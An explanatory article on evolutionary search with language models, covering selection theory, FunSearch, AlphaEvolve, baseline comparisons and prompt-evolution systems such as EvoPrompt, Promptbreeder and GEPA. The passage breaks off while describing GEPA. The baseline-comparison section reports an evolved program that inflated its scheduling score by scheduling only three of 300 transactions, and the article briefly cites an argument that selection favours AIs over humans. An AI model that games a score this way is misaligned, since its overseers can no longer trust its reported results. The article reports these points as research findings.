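# Evolutionary and open-ended training of AI agents: how model-generated prompts, code and behaviour are varied, selected and inherited

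## What has to be true for text or behaviour made by a model to evolve?

Evolutionary computation is a family of search methods modelled on natural selection. A program keeps a population of candidate solutions to a problem, scores them, drops most of the poor ones, makes new candidates by altering or combining the good ones, and repeats. From the 1960s until about 2022, the candidates were mostly strings of digits, lists of numbers or small computer programs, and random edits produced the new variants. Since then, researchers have applied the same cycle to things that language models write or are made of: instructions, source code, the software around an AI agent, an agent's notes to itself, and the models' own numerical parameters. They hope to get better systems with less human labour. AI safety researchers worry that the cycle can also pass on habits that nobody asked for.

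Whether "evolve" is more than a figure of speech here depends on some conditions that biologists and philosophers worked out for organisms.

### The three conditions

The usual statement comes from a geneticist. Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, reduced Darwin's argument to three principles:

1. Variation: the individuals in a population differ in form, physiology or behaviour.
2. Differential fitness: the different forms survive and reproduce at different rates.
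3. Heredity: parents and offspring correlate in how much they contribute to future generations.

While all three conditions hold, the population changes. Inheritance can work by any mechanism, and Lewontin noted that cultural transmission would do as well as genes. Selection doesn't require scarcity. Two strains of bacteria in more broth than they can use still undergo selection if one divides faster. It doesn't require living things either. Lewontin cited test-tube experiments by Spiegelman and his colleagues, in which an enzyme copied RNA molecules with occasional mistakes. One mutant resisted a chemical that slows the copying. With the chemical present, the mutant doubled every 2.0 minutes and the original every 4.1. Without it, both doubled every minute, so the mutant had an advantage only when the chemical was present.

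Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, used a simple case to show a flaw in the wording of the third principle. Suppose tall individuals have more offspring than short ones, and height runs in families. The next generation will be taller, even if height makes no difference to anyone's number of offspring from then on. So the trait has to be heritable, but fitness itself does not, and Lewontin worded his own later versions that way. Godfrey-Smith instead defines evolution by natural selection as change in a population due to inherited variation among its members that causes them to reproduce at different rates. The word "causes" rules out luck, as well as hitchhiking, where a trait spreads only because it happens to accompany a useful one.

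Several of his clarifications apply to text. Heredity requires only that offspring resemble their parents more than randomly chosen members of the two generations resemble each other, so a loose paraphrase of an instruction can inherit from it. Variation need not be random, so a language model's rewrites can qualify even though the model does not edit at random. Selection explains less of the outcome, however, when the changes already lean towards improvement. He also considers the distinction between natural and artificial selection theoretically unimportant within biology, so the process can still count as evolution when a programmer picks the winners.

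Godfrey-Smith counts culling without reproduction as at most a fragment of evolution. For example, a disease can change the proportions of two types in a population by killing one faster than the other, even if nobody reproduces. A common AI counterpart is to have a model write twenty answers and keep the best. The next twenty answers will be no better on average than the first twenty, because none of them descends from the winner.

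The three conditions do not guarantee change even when they all hold. In an example that Godfrey-Smith takes from the philosopher Robert Brandon, richer individuals have more children and wealth runs in families, but children tend to end up a little poorer than their parents, which exactly cancels the gain from the rich having more children. A rewriting step that tends to make good prompts worse could stall an evolutionary search in the same way.

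### The loop of an evolutionary algorithm

An evolutionary algorithm is a procedure designed to meet the three conditions. Its designer first decides how to write a candidate down. Eiben and Smith (2012), in *Evolutionary Algorithms*, use the example of the integer 18, which is 10010 in binary. The string 10010 is the genotype, or genome, which is the stored information that the algorithm copies and edits. The number 18 is the phenotype, which is what the genome stands for and what gets scored. If the task is to find a number with a large square, 18 scores 324. Edits of the same size in the genome can change the score by very different amounts. Flipping the last digit of 10010 gives 19, which scores 361, while flipping the second digit gives 26, which scores 676.

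The algorithm first fills a population with candidates, usually random ones. Some practitioners add solutions they already know to be good, although Eiben and Schoenauer warn in *Evolutionary Computing* that having no bias is better than having a wrong one. A fitness function then scores every candidate, which Eiben and Schoenauer say takes up 99% of the computation in most real-world problems.

The scores determine which candidates become parents. *The Basics*, a chapter of a 2025 textbook on evolving neural networks, describes the common rules. Roulette-wheel selection gives each candidate a chance in proportion to its fitness. Tournament selection draws a small group at random and picks the best candidate in it, and truncation selection picks only the top-scoring part of the population. Many designs leave weak candidates some chance of becoming parents, because a search that keeps only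 the current best candidates tends to get stuck on a local optimum, a solution that no small change improves.

Variation operators turn parents into offspring. Mutation changes one parent slightly, while crossover, also called recombination, mixes two or more. The offspring are then scored, and a replacement rule fills the next generation, either from the offspring alone or from parents and offspring in competition. A strong candidate can become a parent many times, but at replacement, as Eiben and Schoenauer point out, each individual either stays or disappears for good. The loop ends when some candidate is good enough or the computing budget runs out.

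Throughout evolution, selection raises average quality but reduces diversity, which variation restores while lowering quality somewhat. If selection outweighs variation too early, the population converges on one small region of the search space and becomes many near-copies of a single idea, all of which still need scoring.

### The terms of language models

A large language model is a neural network trained on large amounts of text to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Training adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. A prompt is the written instruction that a user or program gives the model. The context is everything the model can read as it writes, including the prompt, the conversation so far, and any documents or search results. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, more specific set of examples, and it changes the weights.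 Reinforcement learning adjusts the weights to make behaviour that earns a reward more likely. An agent is a model running inside software, called the scaffold, that lets it take actions such as running code or searching the web, see the results, and act again.

Changing a prompt doesn't change the model's weights. *Synergies with Generative AI*, a later chapter of the same textbook, gives this as the reason prompts suit evolutionary search so well, because anyone who can send text to a commercial model can evolve prompts for it without access to its internals. Evolutionary search also avoids a difficulty in reinforcement learning known as credit assignment. When a reward arrives after a long series of actions, a reinforcement learning algorithm has to work out which actions led to it, whereas an evolutionary algorithm only scores the whole performance.

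### A small example

Suppose someone wants an instruction that gets a model to answer school arithmetic problems correctly. The genome is a one-line instruction, the phenotype is the answers the model gives when it receives that instruction, and fitness is the number of correct answers out of 100. All the numbers are invented.

| Generation | Instruction | Origin | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Answer the question. | starting set | 40 |
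| 1 | Solve the problem carefully. | starting set | 50 |
| 1 | Write out each step before the answer. | starting set | 60 |
| 1 | List the known quantities, then calculate. | starting set | 70 |
| 2 | Write each step on its own line before the answer. | mutation of the 60 | 64 |
| 2 | List the known quantities, then estimate. | mutation of the 70 | 52 |
| 2 | List the known quantities, then write out each step before the answer. | crossover | 80 |
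| 2 | Write out the known quantities before the answer. | crossover | 68 |

The first generation averages 55. Truncation selection makes parents of the top two, and their four offspring average 66, a gain of 11 points. The Price equation, which Godfrey-Smith uses to test the three conditions, splits such a gain in two:

change in the mean of z = Cov(w, z) + E(wΔz)

Here z is the trait, in this case the score, w is an individual's number of offspring divided by the average, and Δz is its offspring's mean score minus its own. The first term, a covariance, measures the extent to which high scores go with many offspring. The second is the average change in score from parent to offspring, weighted by each parent's number of offspring.

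In the example, the two losers have a w of 0 and the two parents a w of 2 (each crossover child counts half to each parent). The first term is 10, the parents' average of 65 minus the whole population's 55. The second is 1, the offspring's average of 66 minus the parents' 65. Exact copies of the two parents would therefore have produced 10 of the 11 points of improvement. Rewriting added only one point to the average, and one rewrite scored below both parents, but the crossover scored 80, and copying could not have produced a score above 70.

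Without heredity, the gain would disappear. If the new instructions were unrelated to the parents and on average as good as the first four, the second term would be −10 and the mean would fall back to 55. The result also depends on the replacement rule. If the offspring replace all of the first four, the new population averages 66. If the best four of all eight are kept instead, they score 80, 70, 68 and 64, an average of 70.5.

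An instruction that works 70% of the time will quite often score 65 or 75 on a hundred questions, so the gap between the 64 and the 68 may be due to chance. If it is, preferring the 68 is what biologists call drift, or change by accident, and fails Godfrey-Smith's causal requirement. Whole runs also vary by chance. Eiben and Schoenauer call the results of a single run meaningless and write that a typical analysis covers more than fifteen runs.

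### What can serve as the genome

Prompts are the easiest case, but anything that is stored, copied with changes, and kept or dropped according to results can evolve.

| Genome | Who or what copies it | What selects it |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | A search program, or a person with copy and paste | The model's scores on test questions; users' liking for it |
| Program | A search program that hands the old code to a mutation operator or a model | Tests of correctness, speed or quality |
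| Scaffold | A developer, or an agent that edits a copy of its own code | The agent's success on a set of tasks |
| Memory or skill library (an agent's stored notes and procedures) | The agent, when it reuses and revises an entry; a developer who hands the store to a new agent | Success in use, and how often the agent retrieves the entry |
| Weights | Anyone who copies the file, trains it further or merges it with another | Test scores, release decisions, downloads |
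| Training data | Developers who reuse a dataset; a model whose outputs train another model | Data filters, and the success of the models trained on it |

Towards the bottom of the table, "copying" has a looser meaning. A model that a laboratory trains from scratch shares no weights with its predecessor, but Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, still counts it as a descendant. He restates Lewontin's conditions for AI systems as variation, retention and differential fitness. Retention requires only that later versions tend to resemble earlier ones, so reproduction in the ordinary sense is unnecessary. He accepts imitation as enough, and also the reuse of architectures, datasets and training environments that worked well before.

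He is justified in dropping literal copying, which Lewontin never required. But resemblance alone is not enough. If every developer trained on much the same text from the web, every new model would resemble every old one about equally, and there would be no separate lines of descent for selection to act on. Godfrey-Smith's comparative standard is a better test, because it counts a new model as inheriting from its predecessor only if it resembles that predecessor more than it resembles other models of the same age. Researchers can measure this, and the answer may differ from trait to trait.

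### Traits acquired during life

Jean-Baptiste Lamarck, a French naturalist who wrote half a century before *On the Origin of Species*, held that animals pass on changes they acquire through use and habit. In what is now called Darwinian inheritance, they don't pass on such changes, so a blacksmith's children do not inherit the strong arms their parent developed at work. The ordinary evolutionary algorithm is Darwinian in this sense because, as Eiben and Smith write, its individuals are static objects and only the population changes.

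Software has no barrier between body and germ cells, though, and programmers have long taken advantage of that. Memetic algorithms, an older kind of evolutionary algorithm, can improve each new candidate by local search before it competes. If the improved version is the one that reproduces, the inheritance is Lamarckian. Prompts can be evolved in the same way. *Synergies with Generative AI* describes Promptbreeder, a prompt-evolving system that Fernando and colleagues built in 2023. Its "Lamarckian mutation" operator gives the model the working-out of a problem and has it write a new prompt from that, so behaviour feeds back into the genome. This happens even more directly when an agent writes a lesson into its memory and a later agent loads it, or when a developer fine-tunes a model and distributes the result.

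Lamarckian inheritance can satisfy all three of Lewontin's conditions, because they don't specify how traits are inherited. It can also speed up evolution, since a population doesn't have to wait for a lucky mutation. An individual's discoveries can reach all its descendants in a single generation, though so can its mistakes.

### Before 2022

Alan Turing proposed a "genetical or evolutionary search" in 1948, by Eiben and Smith's account, and Bremermann was running computer experiments by 1962. Three schools then developed separately. Fogel evolved simple automata, Rechenberg and Schwefel in Germany evolved lists of real numbers, and John Holland evolved strings of bits with what he called genetic algorithms. Holland's book *Adaptation in Natural and Artificial Systems* appeared in 1975. Crossover was essential to his school but absent from the early work of the other two. In the early 1990s,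 John Koza's genetic programming added a fourth school, which evolves computer programs represented as trees so that crossover can swap a branch of one program for a branch of another.

In another tradition, nobody ranks the candidates, and the programs that last and copy themselves become more common. Schmidgall and Hays (2021), in *Evolutionary Self-Replication as a Mechanism for Producing Artificial Intelligence*, call this natural selection and class ordinary evolutionary algorithms as artificial selection. They trace the tradition to Darwin, a 1961 game at Bell Labs in which programs competed to stop one another from running. In Tierra, a later system, programs copied themselves inside a computer, and tens of thousands of distinct programs descended from a single ancestor. Avida built on Tierra but used different rules, and its digital organisms evolved the ability to solve logic puzzles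 that rewarded them with computing time. In most work of both kinds, mutations flipped a bit or swapped an instruction regardless of what the code did. From 2022, researchers began using language models to make the edits.

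## How does a language model produce variation, and does evolution add anything?

A random edit to a program usually breaks it. The line of Python `if weight <= capacity:` has 22 characters, and replacing any one of them with another of the 95 printable characters gives 2,068 possible mutants. Nearly all of these contain a misspelt name or a syntax error. A handful still run and do something different, such as the one with `>=` in place of `<=`. But a change that a programmer might want, like adding the weight of the packaging before the comparison, takes about a dozen correct characters at once. A search that edits one random character at a time would have to pass through a series of broken programs to get there, and selection would discard them all.

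Koza's branch-swapping crossover avoids syntax errors, but few of the offspring are useful because the operator picks branches without regard to the code's purpose. Classical systems compensate by generating many candidates, and *PACEvolve* (Yan, Peng and colleagues, 2026) puts the number at more than a million.

A language model makes better guesses because it has learned from what people wrote, and people mostly write code that parses, uses variables that exist and serves some purpose. Asked to improve a program, it will most likely change it much as a programmer would. It can also read the comments, the function names and the score, so it can aim a change at a known weakness.

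This makes evolutionary search far more efficient, but it also makes it harder to tell how much evolution contributes. Godfrey-Smith pointed out that selection explains less of the outcome when the variation is already biased towards improvement, and a model's edits are strongly biased that way. Asking the model the same question a thousand times and keeping the best answer might have worked just as well.

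### The first systems

In *Evolution through Large Models*, Lehman and colleagues (2022) trained a model on diffs (the lines removed and added in a revision), each paired with the programmer's note on what the revision was for. To mutate a program, they gave the model the code and a note describing a change, and the model wrote a matching revision. Each program built a creature out of masses and springs in a simulated two-dimensional world and was scored on how far the creature travelled. The search found hundreds of thousands of working programs for a task absent from the model's training data.

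In *Language Model Crossover*, Meyerson and colleagues (2023) generated variation without the special training. They listed several parents in a prompt and took the offspring from the text the model wrote next. Language models continue patterns, so if three parent equations have something in common, the next equation tends to share it while mixing their other details. The same procedure recombines sentences, programs or anything else that fits in a prompt.

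*Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, December 2023) describes FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system that searches for new mathematics by having a language model write new versions of programs. The user writes a program with one part missing, such as a function that decides which point to add next, and the model writes only that part. Each prompt shows two earlier versions of the function, the worse one first, followed by the heading of an empty third version for the model to complete. The system stores programs that run in a database divided into islands, which are populations that evolve separately. From time to time it empties the worst islands and restarts them with copies of good programs from the others. FunSearch found a cap set (a collection of grid points with no three in a line) of 512 points in eight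 dimensions, beating the previous record of 496. It also produced a new rule for online bin packing, the problem of putting items into bins as they arrive without knowing which items will follow.

### AlphaEvolve

FunSearch evolved single functions. Its successor AlphaEvolve, which Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, introduced, can edit whole codebases. Its loop, which *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) also outlines, goes roughly like this:

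1. The user supplies a description of the problem, a program to start from, and an evaluator, which is code that runs any candidate and scores it.
2. AlphaEvolve draws some earlier programs from its database and assembles a prompt from them, their scores and a pool of instructions.
3. Gemini models propose changes. According to Google DeepMind (2025), the fast Gemini Flash covers a breadth of ideas and the stronger Gemini Pro adds depth. An edit usually names a passage to find and a passage to put in its place, so the model needn't retype a long file.
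4. The system compiles the edited program, and the evaluator runs and scores it.
5. The best correct programs enter the database. Islands, along with a grid that keeps the best program of each type (MAP-Elites), stop an early leader from filling it with near-copies.

No person has to judge the candidates, but this limits the method to problems where a computer can.

Novikov and colleagues reported a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Strassen's 1969 method needs. They also arranged 593 equal spheres to touch a central sphere in 11 dimensions, one more than the previous record. Google says a scheduling rule that AlphaEvolve wrote recovers 0.7% of the company's worldwide computing capacity. A faster low-level routine sped up one part of Gemini's training by 23% and cut the total training time by 1%.

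Mathematicians later tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), and by May 2026 engineers were adapting it to speed up computation on encrypted data on Google's own chips. Google now documents it as a cloud product for hard optimization problems. Others have built open versions, including OpenEvolve, which follows the published design, and Sakana AI's ShinkaEvolve, which adds a filter that rejects candidates too similar to old ones and a rule for choosing which model to call. A third open version, *CodeEvolve* (2025), matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine problems, and beat both OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve on six of nine with matched budgets.

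People still do much of the work. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of AlphaEvolve's users, describes experts who spent many months finding the constraints and scoring rules that would steer the system to valid solutions.

### Mutation with the selection taken out

An evolutionary search needs a steady supply of new variants. In *Mutation Without Variation*, Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026) removed selection to see whether a model keeps supplying them. They asked a model to mutate a short program that steers an agent around a grid, then to mutate the mutated program, and so on for 300 steps. They accepted every valid program, no matter how it behaved.

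They counted distinct programs and distinct skeletons, which are programs with the details blanked out. For example, the skeleton of `IF(IS_WALL(FORWARD), TURN_LEFT, MOVE_FORWARD)` is `IF(PRED(DIR), ACTION, ACTION)`. Swapping left for right makes a new program but not a new skeleton.

The main experiment used Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, with 50 wordings of the request and three starting programs, for a total of 150 chains. The median chain visited about 10 skeletons in 300 steps, and 87% of the chains visited fewer than 20. Chains using classical mutation, which replaces a random branch with another random branch, visited about 143 skeletons from the same starting points. Some of the model's chains ended up alternating between two programs.

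The wording of the prompt greatly affected how much variation a model produced. The prompt "Generate a program with a small mutation applied" produced an average of 1.7 skeletons over 30 repeated chains, while "Generate a program that includes exploratory modifications" produced 140, about as many as the classical operator. Models differed just as much, though Gurkan and colleagues ran each model only once per prompt. One chain from Claude Sonnet 4 never left its first skeleton, while GPT-5 Mini with reasoning switched on reached 225 in its most varied chain.

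The model was asked for small changes, so it is hardly surprising that it made them. The count measures only novelty. Nobody checked whether any of the 143 classical skeletons steered the agent well, and most random branches presumably don't. The toy language is also much narrower than Python. Still, a designer who relies on the model for new structure may not get any, because the model tends to drift back to forms it already favours (its prior). Gurkan and colleagues suggest running such a chain first to find a prompt that keeps the model exploring.

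Yan and colleagues found that selection often fails to push a model out of these ruts. They ran more than 200 evolution experiments, many on recovering the equation of an oscillator from data. Runs that didn't find a good equation early tended never to find one. In ten runs of OpenEvolve, each 1,000 iterations long, the worst run's error was more than a thousand times the best's. They attribute the stagnation to the prompt, which fills up with failed attempts until the model keeps proposing similar ones.

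PACEvolve, their remedy, watches for stagnation. If *s* is the best error so far and *r* the target, then progress at step *t* is the share of the remaining gap that the step closed:

R<sub>t</sub> = (s<sub>t−1</sub> − s<sub>t</sub>) / (s<sub>t−1</sub> − r)

With a target of zero, a drop from 10 to 8 counts as much as a drop from 1 to 0.8, since both close a fifth of the gap. When a running average of R falls below a threshold, the system returns to an earlier state, preferably a very early one, and deletes the recent history from the prompt. If another island is further ahead, it may borrow from that island instead. PACEvolve also keeps a permanent list of discarded ideas so that the model doesn't rediscover them. Yan and colleagues report better results than existing systems on this task and two others.

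### The same budget without evolution

To show that evolution adds anything, a search that makes a thousand calls to a model has to beat a thousand independent calls, and few of the early papers checked whether it did. Even so, in 2024 it seemed clear that a model needed some kind of search around it. *LLM4AD* (2024), a software platform for designing algorithms, included several evolutionary methods on the grounds that language models alone often fell short, even with careful prompting.

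Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, compared ShinkaEvolve with two simple baselines on nine of AlphaEvolve's mathematical problems, giving each method $20 per problem. Independent sampling generates many programs and keeps the best. Sequential sampling generates a batch, then adds a few programs to the next prompt, chosen at random from those that ran. A program's score does not affect its chance of becoming a parent, so sequential sampling has inheritance but almost no selection. All methods used Gemini 2.5 models and the same bare prompts.

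| Problem | Better is | AlphaEvolve | ShinkaEvolve | Independent | Sequential |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Touching spheres in 11 dimensions | higher | 593 | 402 | 438 | 438 |
| Heilbronn triangles | higher | 0.0365 | 0.0356 | 0.0334 | 0.0365 |
| Circle packing | higher | 2.63586 | 2.63598 | 2.632 | 2.63590 |
| First autocorrelation inequality | lower | 1.505 | 1.522 | 1.535 | 1.519 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality | higher | 0.8962 | 0.8955 | 0.8739 | 0.8795 |
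| Uncertainty inequality | lower | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 |

Across all nine problems, independent sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four, and sequential sampling did so on six. AlphaEvolve's results used an unknown and probably much larger budget. ShinkaEvolve was run only once per problem because of the cost, which weakens the comparison. However, the authors weren't hostile to ShinkaEvolve, since Risi works at Sakana AI and Gideoni interned there.

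How people set up the problem mattered more than which search method they chose. On circle packing, ShinkaEvolve found the best known answer in all three runs with its usual prompt, which contains many expert hints, and in one of three runs without the hints. AlphaEvolve had improved the bound in the uncertainty inequality from 0.3523 to 0.3521. When Gideoni and colleagues rewrote the problem so that programs could search a wider class of functions, ShinkaEvolve and both simple methods all reached 0.3482. This fits with the months AlphaEvolve's users spent on their constraints and scoring rules.

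They found a similar problem when the candidates were scaffolds for answering competition mathematics questions. Each search tested a scaffold three times, so it tended to pick one that had scored well by luck. Over ten runs each, ShinkaEvolve's scaffold and the one from independent sampling performed indistinguishably, and both did worse than asking the model several times and taking a majority vote.

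Comparing methods at equal dollar cost is sensible, but most papers compare them at an equal number of attempts. *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026) showed how much this can favour evolution. An evolutionary prompt includes the parent program and part of the archive, and both grow during the run. In 600 runs on five tasks, using OpenEvolve and two related systems, an evolved candidate used between 16,000 and 39,000 tokens, while an independent sample used between 4,000 and 6,000. Evolution therefore gets about six times the computation for the same number of attempts.

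Oved and colleagues compared evolution with sampling using the same model (GPT-5 mini), evaluator and total number of tokens. Evolution beat sampling by 23% to 28% on three of the 15 pairs of task and system. On the other 12 its advantage was 5% or less, including one case where it did slightly worse. Before a correction, one of the largest margins came from a program that scored five times the baseline at scheduling 300 transactions by scheduling only three of them. Once they excluded such programs, that advantage fell to 2%.

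They say evolution's advantage is often an "accounting artifact", which overstates their own results. With the invalid programs excluded from the scheduling task, the advantage averaged 9% at equal attempts and 7% at equal tokens. It was therefore already small on most tasks at equal attempts, and comparing at equal tokens reduced it only slightly. The test also somewhat favours sampling, because it stops when the pool of samples runs out, about a fifth of the way through the evolutionary data, while evolution was still improving.

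All three large wins came on the Heilbronn problem, which asks for points placed so that the smallest triangle formed by any three of them is as large as possible. Independent sampling also did worst on Heilbronn in Gideoni and colleagues' table, behind both methods that showed the model earlier programs. Oved and colleagues think that Heilbronn solutions can be improved through a long series of small steps, so editing a good one keeps helping. On their other four tasks, a fresh attempt is nearly as good and much cheaper.

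### When the offspring don't accumulate anything

*Dictionaries, Not Darwin* (Li, 2026) found that evolution did no better than independent sampling at discovering equations, a task that should suit evolution because a formula has parts that a later attempt could keep. Each method had three runs on each of 25 problems, with 100 calls to the same model per run. Evolution from selected parents and independent sampling each solved 16 of the 75 cases, while asking the model to combine the best parts of several parents solved only 11. By the accounting of Oved and colleagues, giving each method the same number of calls would have favoured evolution.

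The quality of a run's first, independent proposals largely predicted its final result. Given one run that ended well and one that didn't, it was enough to identify the better run about 96% of the time. Yan and colleagues noticed much the same in their oscillator runs.

Li then extracted the terms from 100 independent formulas, added some standard mathematical terms, and used an ordinary statistical procedure to find the combination of up to six terms that best fitted the data. This solved 50 of the 75 cases. The right terms had often been scattered across several proposals, and the model had not combined them. On a public benchmark of 239 problems, the method found numerically accurate formulas for 73.2%, against 49.2% for the best published result with the same model, and used a tenth as many model calls. That comparison leaves out the extra computation the method does outside the model.

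The title of Li's paper somewhat understates the role of evolution, since the method makes variants, recombines their parts and selects among the combinations, all within one generation. In this work, the language model fails as the crossover operator. Its usefulness as a source of terms also varied. In the 75 development cases, the method solved 35 with standard terms alone and 50 with the model's terms added, but in 90 further cases that Li had held back, it solved 24 with standard terms alone and 23 with the model's terms added.

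Results for programs were more mixed. On easy online bin packing, no form of evolution clearly beat independent sampling. On harder versions, with 400 calls each, a search that kept a population outside the model and recombined its members beat sampling in seven of nine comparisons and tied in the other two. Crossover between two parents beat sampling in eight of nine with only 100 calls. The usual loop, which feeds winners back as parents for 20 generations, beat sampling in five and did worse in three. The comparisons used one model, and Li dropped some runs because of billing and API errors, so the results show at most that keeping a population can help on some harder problems.

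### Keeping the best program without a population

*SimpleEvol* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) replaces the population with a single lineage of programs. At each step the model is given the best program so far, recent scores and error messages, and a summary of what it has already tried, and it writes the next program. The paper compares this method with FunSearch and with EoH and ReEvo, two more elaborate evolutionary systems, at 820 generated programs each, using ten models and three runs per model.

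The task was to write rules for problems like the travelling salesman, which asks for the shortest route through every city. With GPT-5 mini and 50 cities, SimpleEvol's rule gave routes 4.8% longer than the reference solution, compared with 5.5% for FunSearch, 6.8% for EoH and 8.0% for ReEvo. SimpleEvol also gained the most from stronger models, and the most complicated system gained the least. Zhu and colleagues see this as an example of the "bitter lesson", Richard Sutton's observation that general methods which use more computation eventually beat methods built on human know-how. Four systems are weak evidence for such a trend. Zhu and colleagues also compared the systems at equal numbers of programs rather than tokens, although they report similar costs overall.

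The experiment did not include independent sampling among the methods it compared, so it can't show that inheritance is useless, and one of its tests suggests that inheritance helps. With the weaker GPT-4.1 nano, removing the best program so far from the prompt raised the gap from 10.0% to 14.6% on the 50-city problem and from 3.1% to 11.5% on a delivery-routing problem. No other removal worsened the results as much. SimpleEvol still produces offspring from a parent program, but it has few mechanisms for managing either.

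Evolution might still help, because a population keeps candidates that aren't yet the best. Ogawa and Mori (2026), in *T-GADE*, built a selection rule with an adjustable preference for diversity. At intermediate settings, more than half of the improvements descended from survivors that were not the best in the population. A search that followed a single line of descent would have lost those ancestors. But one of their two versions did best on its training problems with the preference for diversity set to zero.

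### Letting the model run experiments

Most of these systems ask the model to write a program without trying it out. *AgenticEvolve* (Peng, Lan and colleagues, 2026) lets the model experiment first. Each island belongs to one agent, which edits a program, writes scripts to test ideas about it, and submits it for scoring when ready. Agents can look up each other's programs in the archive. Peng and colleagues compared this system with OpenEvolve and with an otherwise identical version that had the experiments switched off. All three used the same models, starting programs and hidden test problems.

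One agent working on bin packing generated 400 practice sequences and looked at where the standard rule wasted space. It found that 58% of the waste was in bins with less than 20 units left, too little for any item. It then estimated how much space a bin would end up wasting, given the room left in it, and wrote a rule that puts each item where it lowers this estimate the most. After ten experiments, its first submission cut the excess bins from 6.6% to 5.4% on the hidden problems.

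Across three models with five runs each, experiments lowered the final excess by about two percentage points compared with the version without them. They also helped on a job-scheduling task. On a standard set of bin-packing problems that no method had seen, AgenticEvolve averaged an excess of 2.9% to 4.1% depending on the model, against 5.3% for FunSearch's published rule. The version without experiments and OpenEvolve were both between 5.0% and 5.6%, with no significant difference between them on the hidden problems.

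The versions with and without experiments made the same number of submissions, but experiments made a run several times as expensive. At equal cost, AgenticEvolve still did better on bin packing with every model. On job scheduling, the version without experiments was ahead at first, and with two of the three models AgenticEvolve caught up only after its cost had passed that of a full run of the cheaper version. Also at equal cost, AgenticEvolve did better than OpenEvolve with two models and about as well with the third.

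Ogawa and Mori got a similar effect from a simpler change. They let a model read a program's test results and try to repair the program before selection, which makes the inheritance Lamarckian. With 400 calls each, the repairing version beat EoH in nine of ten paired runs, and its median excess on new bin-packing problems was 0.8%, compared with 3.9% for EoH.

Neither result shows that evolution beats sampling, because AgenticEvolve kept its islands and archive whether experiments were on or off, and T-GADE's comparison had selection on both sides. Peng and colleagues' work on equation discovery provides a closer test. It compared AgenticEvolve with SR-Scientist, a single agent that analyses data and remembers its past equations but has no islands. For about $6.50 each over 12 problems, AgenticEvolve recovered the structure of 11 equations and SR-Scientist six. But the systems differ in other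 ways, and each ran only once per problem. Most of AgenticEvolve's islands also stopped after 2 to 21 submissions, so few of its lines had long to evolve. Nobody has yet given the same agents the same experiments and removed only the archive.

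## In what sense is a prompt a genome?

A prompt is even easier to evolve than a program, because it is a short text that can be copied exactly and almost any rewording of it will still run. Unlike a line of Python, a prompt has no fixed meaning. Its effect depends on the model that runs it, and the only way to find out what it does is to run that model. This makes the comparison with a genome tempting, because genes produce a body through a long process of development rather than describing it, and selection acts on the body.

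### Breeding instructions

Two systems from 2023 set the pattern for later work. One of them, *EvoPrompt* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2023), compares the phrases of a prompt to a sequence of genes. Its first population includes both human-written and model-written prompts. Each generation, the system draws pairs of parents by roulette-wheel selection, which favours prompts with higher scores. GPT-3.5 combines each pair into one prompt and alters the result. The system then keeps the better half of the old and new prompts combined.

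A second version of EvoPrompt borrows from differential evolution, an older method for evolving lists of numbers. That method makes a new candidate by taking one solution and adding a scaled copy of the difference between two others:

y = a + F(b − c)

Nobody can subtract one prompt from another, so the model does something similar in words. It finds the parts where two prompts differ, rewrites only those parts, and works them into the best prompt so far. It then mixes the result with the prompt that the offspring may replace. Guo and colleagues reasoned that the model should not change what two good prompts have in common, because it probably helps.

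They tested both versions on seven text-classification tasks with Alpaca-7b, a small open model. Prompts written by people averaged 71% accuracy, and those evolved by the two versions averaged 76% and 77%. About three-quarters of the gain came from two tasks where the human prompts did badly. In one of them, telling subjective sentences from objective ones, accuracy with the human prompt was 49.75%, no better than guessing. The second version raised this to 75.55%.

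EvoPrompt's instructions for crossing and mutating prompts never change. Fernando, Banarse and colleagues (2023), in *Promptbreeder*, let those instructions evolve too. Each individual in their population usually consists of two task-prompts, which the model applies one after the other to a question, and a mutation-prompt, which tells the model how to rewrite them. If P is a task-prompt, M its mutation-prompt and H a further instruction for rewriting mutation-prompts, then

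P′ = LLM(M + P) and M′ = LLM(H + M)

where + joins two texts end to end. One of the original mutation-prompts asks the model to "say that instruction again in another way" without reusing any of its words. To choose parents, the system draws two individuals, scores them on a batch of 100 training questions, and overwrites the loser with a mutated copy of the winner.

Nothing scores the mutation-prompt M directly. It survives when the task-prompts it is paired with do well, so a mutation-prompt that produces bad rewrites will tend to disappear along with them. This test is loose, though, because a poor mutation-prompt can also survive because it is paired with a good task-prompt that it didn't help write.

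Promptbreeder chooses at random among nine operators, and not all of them involve inheritance. One gives the model the problem description followed by "A list of 100 hints:" and takes the first hint as a new task-prompt. That prompt is an immigrant, with no parent in the population.

On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, Promptbreeder reached 83.9% with Google's PaLM 2-L, using a prompt that was little more than the word "SOLUTION". A rival method had reached 80.2% with a prompt that told the model to take a deep breath and work step by step.

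### GEPA

Both systems select prompts using a single score for each one. A score of 60% doesn't show what went wrong in the other 40% of cases. *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025; presented at ICLR 2026) had the model read a record of what happened and work out the reason.

GEPA evolves systems that contain one or more prompts, and the genome is the system's whole set of prompts. For example, one of its test systems answers questions that need facts from several Wikipedia articles. Some modules summarise the articles found so far and others write search queries, each with its own prompt. Agrawal and colleagues measure effort in rollouts, where a rollout is one run of the system on one task, including the scoring.

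The search goes like this:

1. GEPA starts with a pool that contains only the original system and scores it on every task in a validation set.
2. It picks a parent from the pool and one of the parent's modules, taking the modules in rotation.
3. It runs the parent on three training tasks. It keeps the trace, which includes the module's inputs, reasoning and outputs, along with the score and any written feedback from the scorer, such as a compiler's error message.
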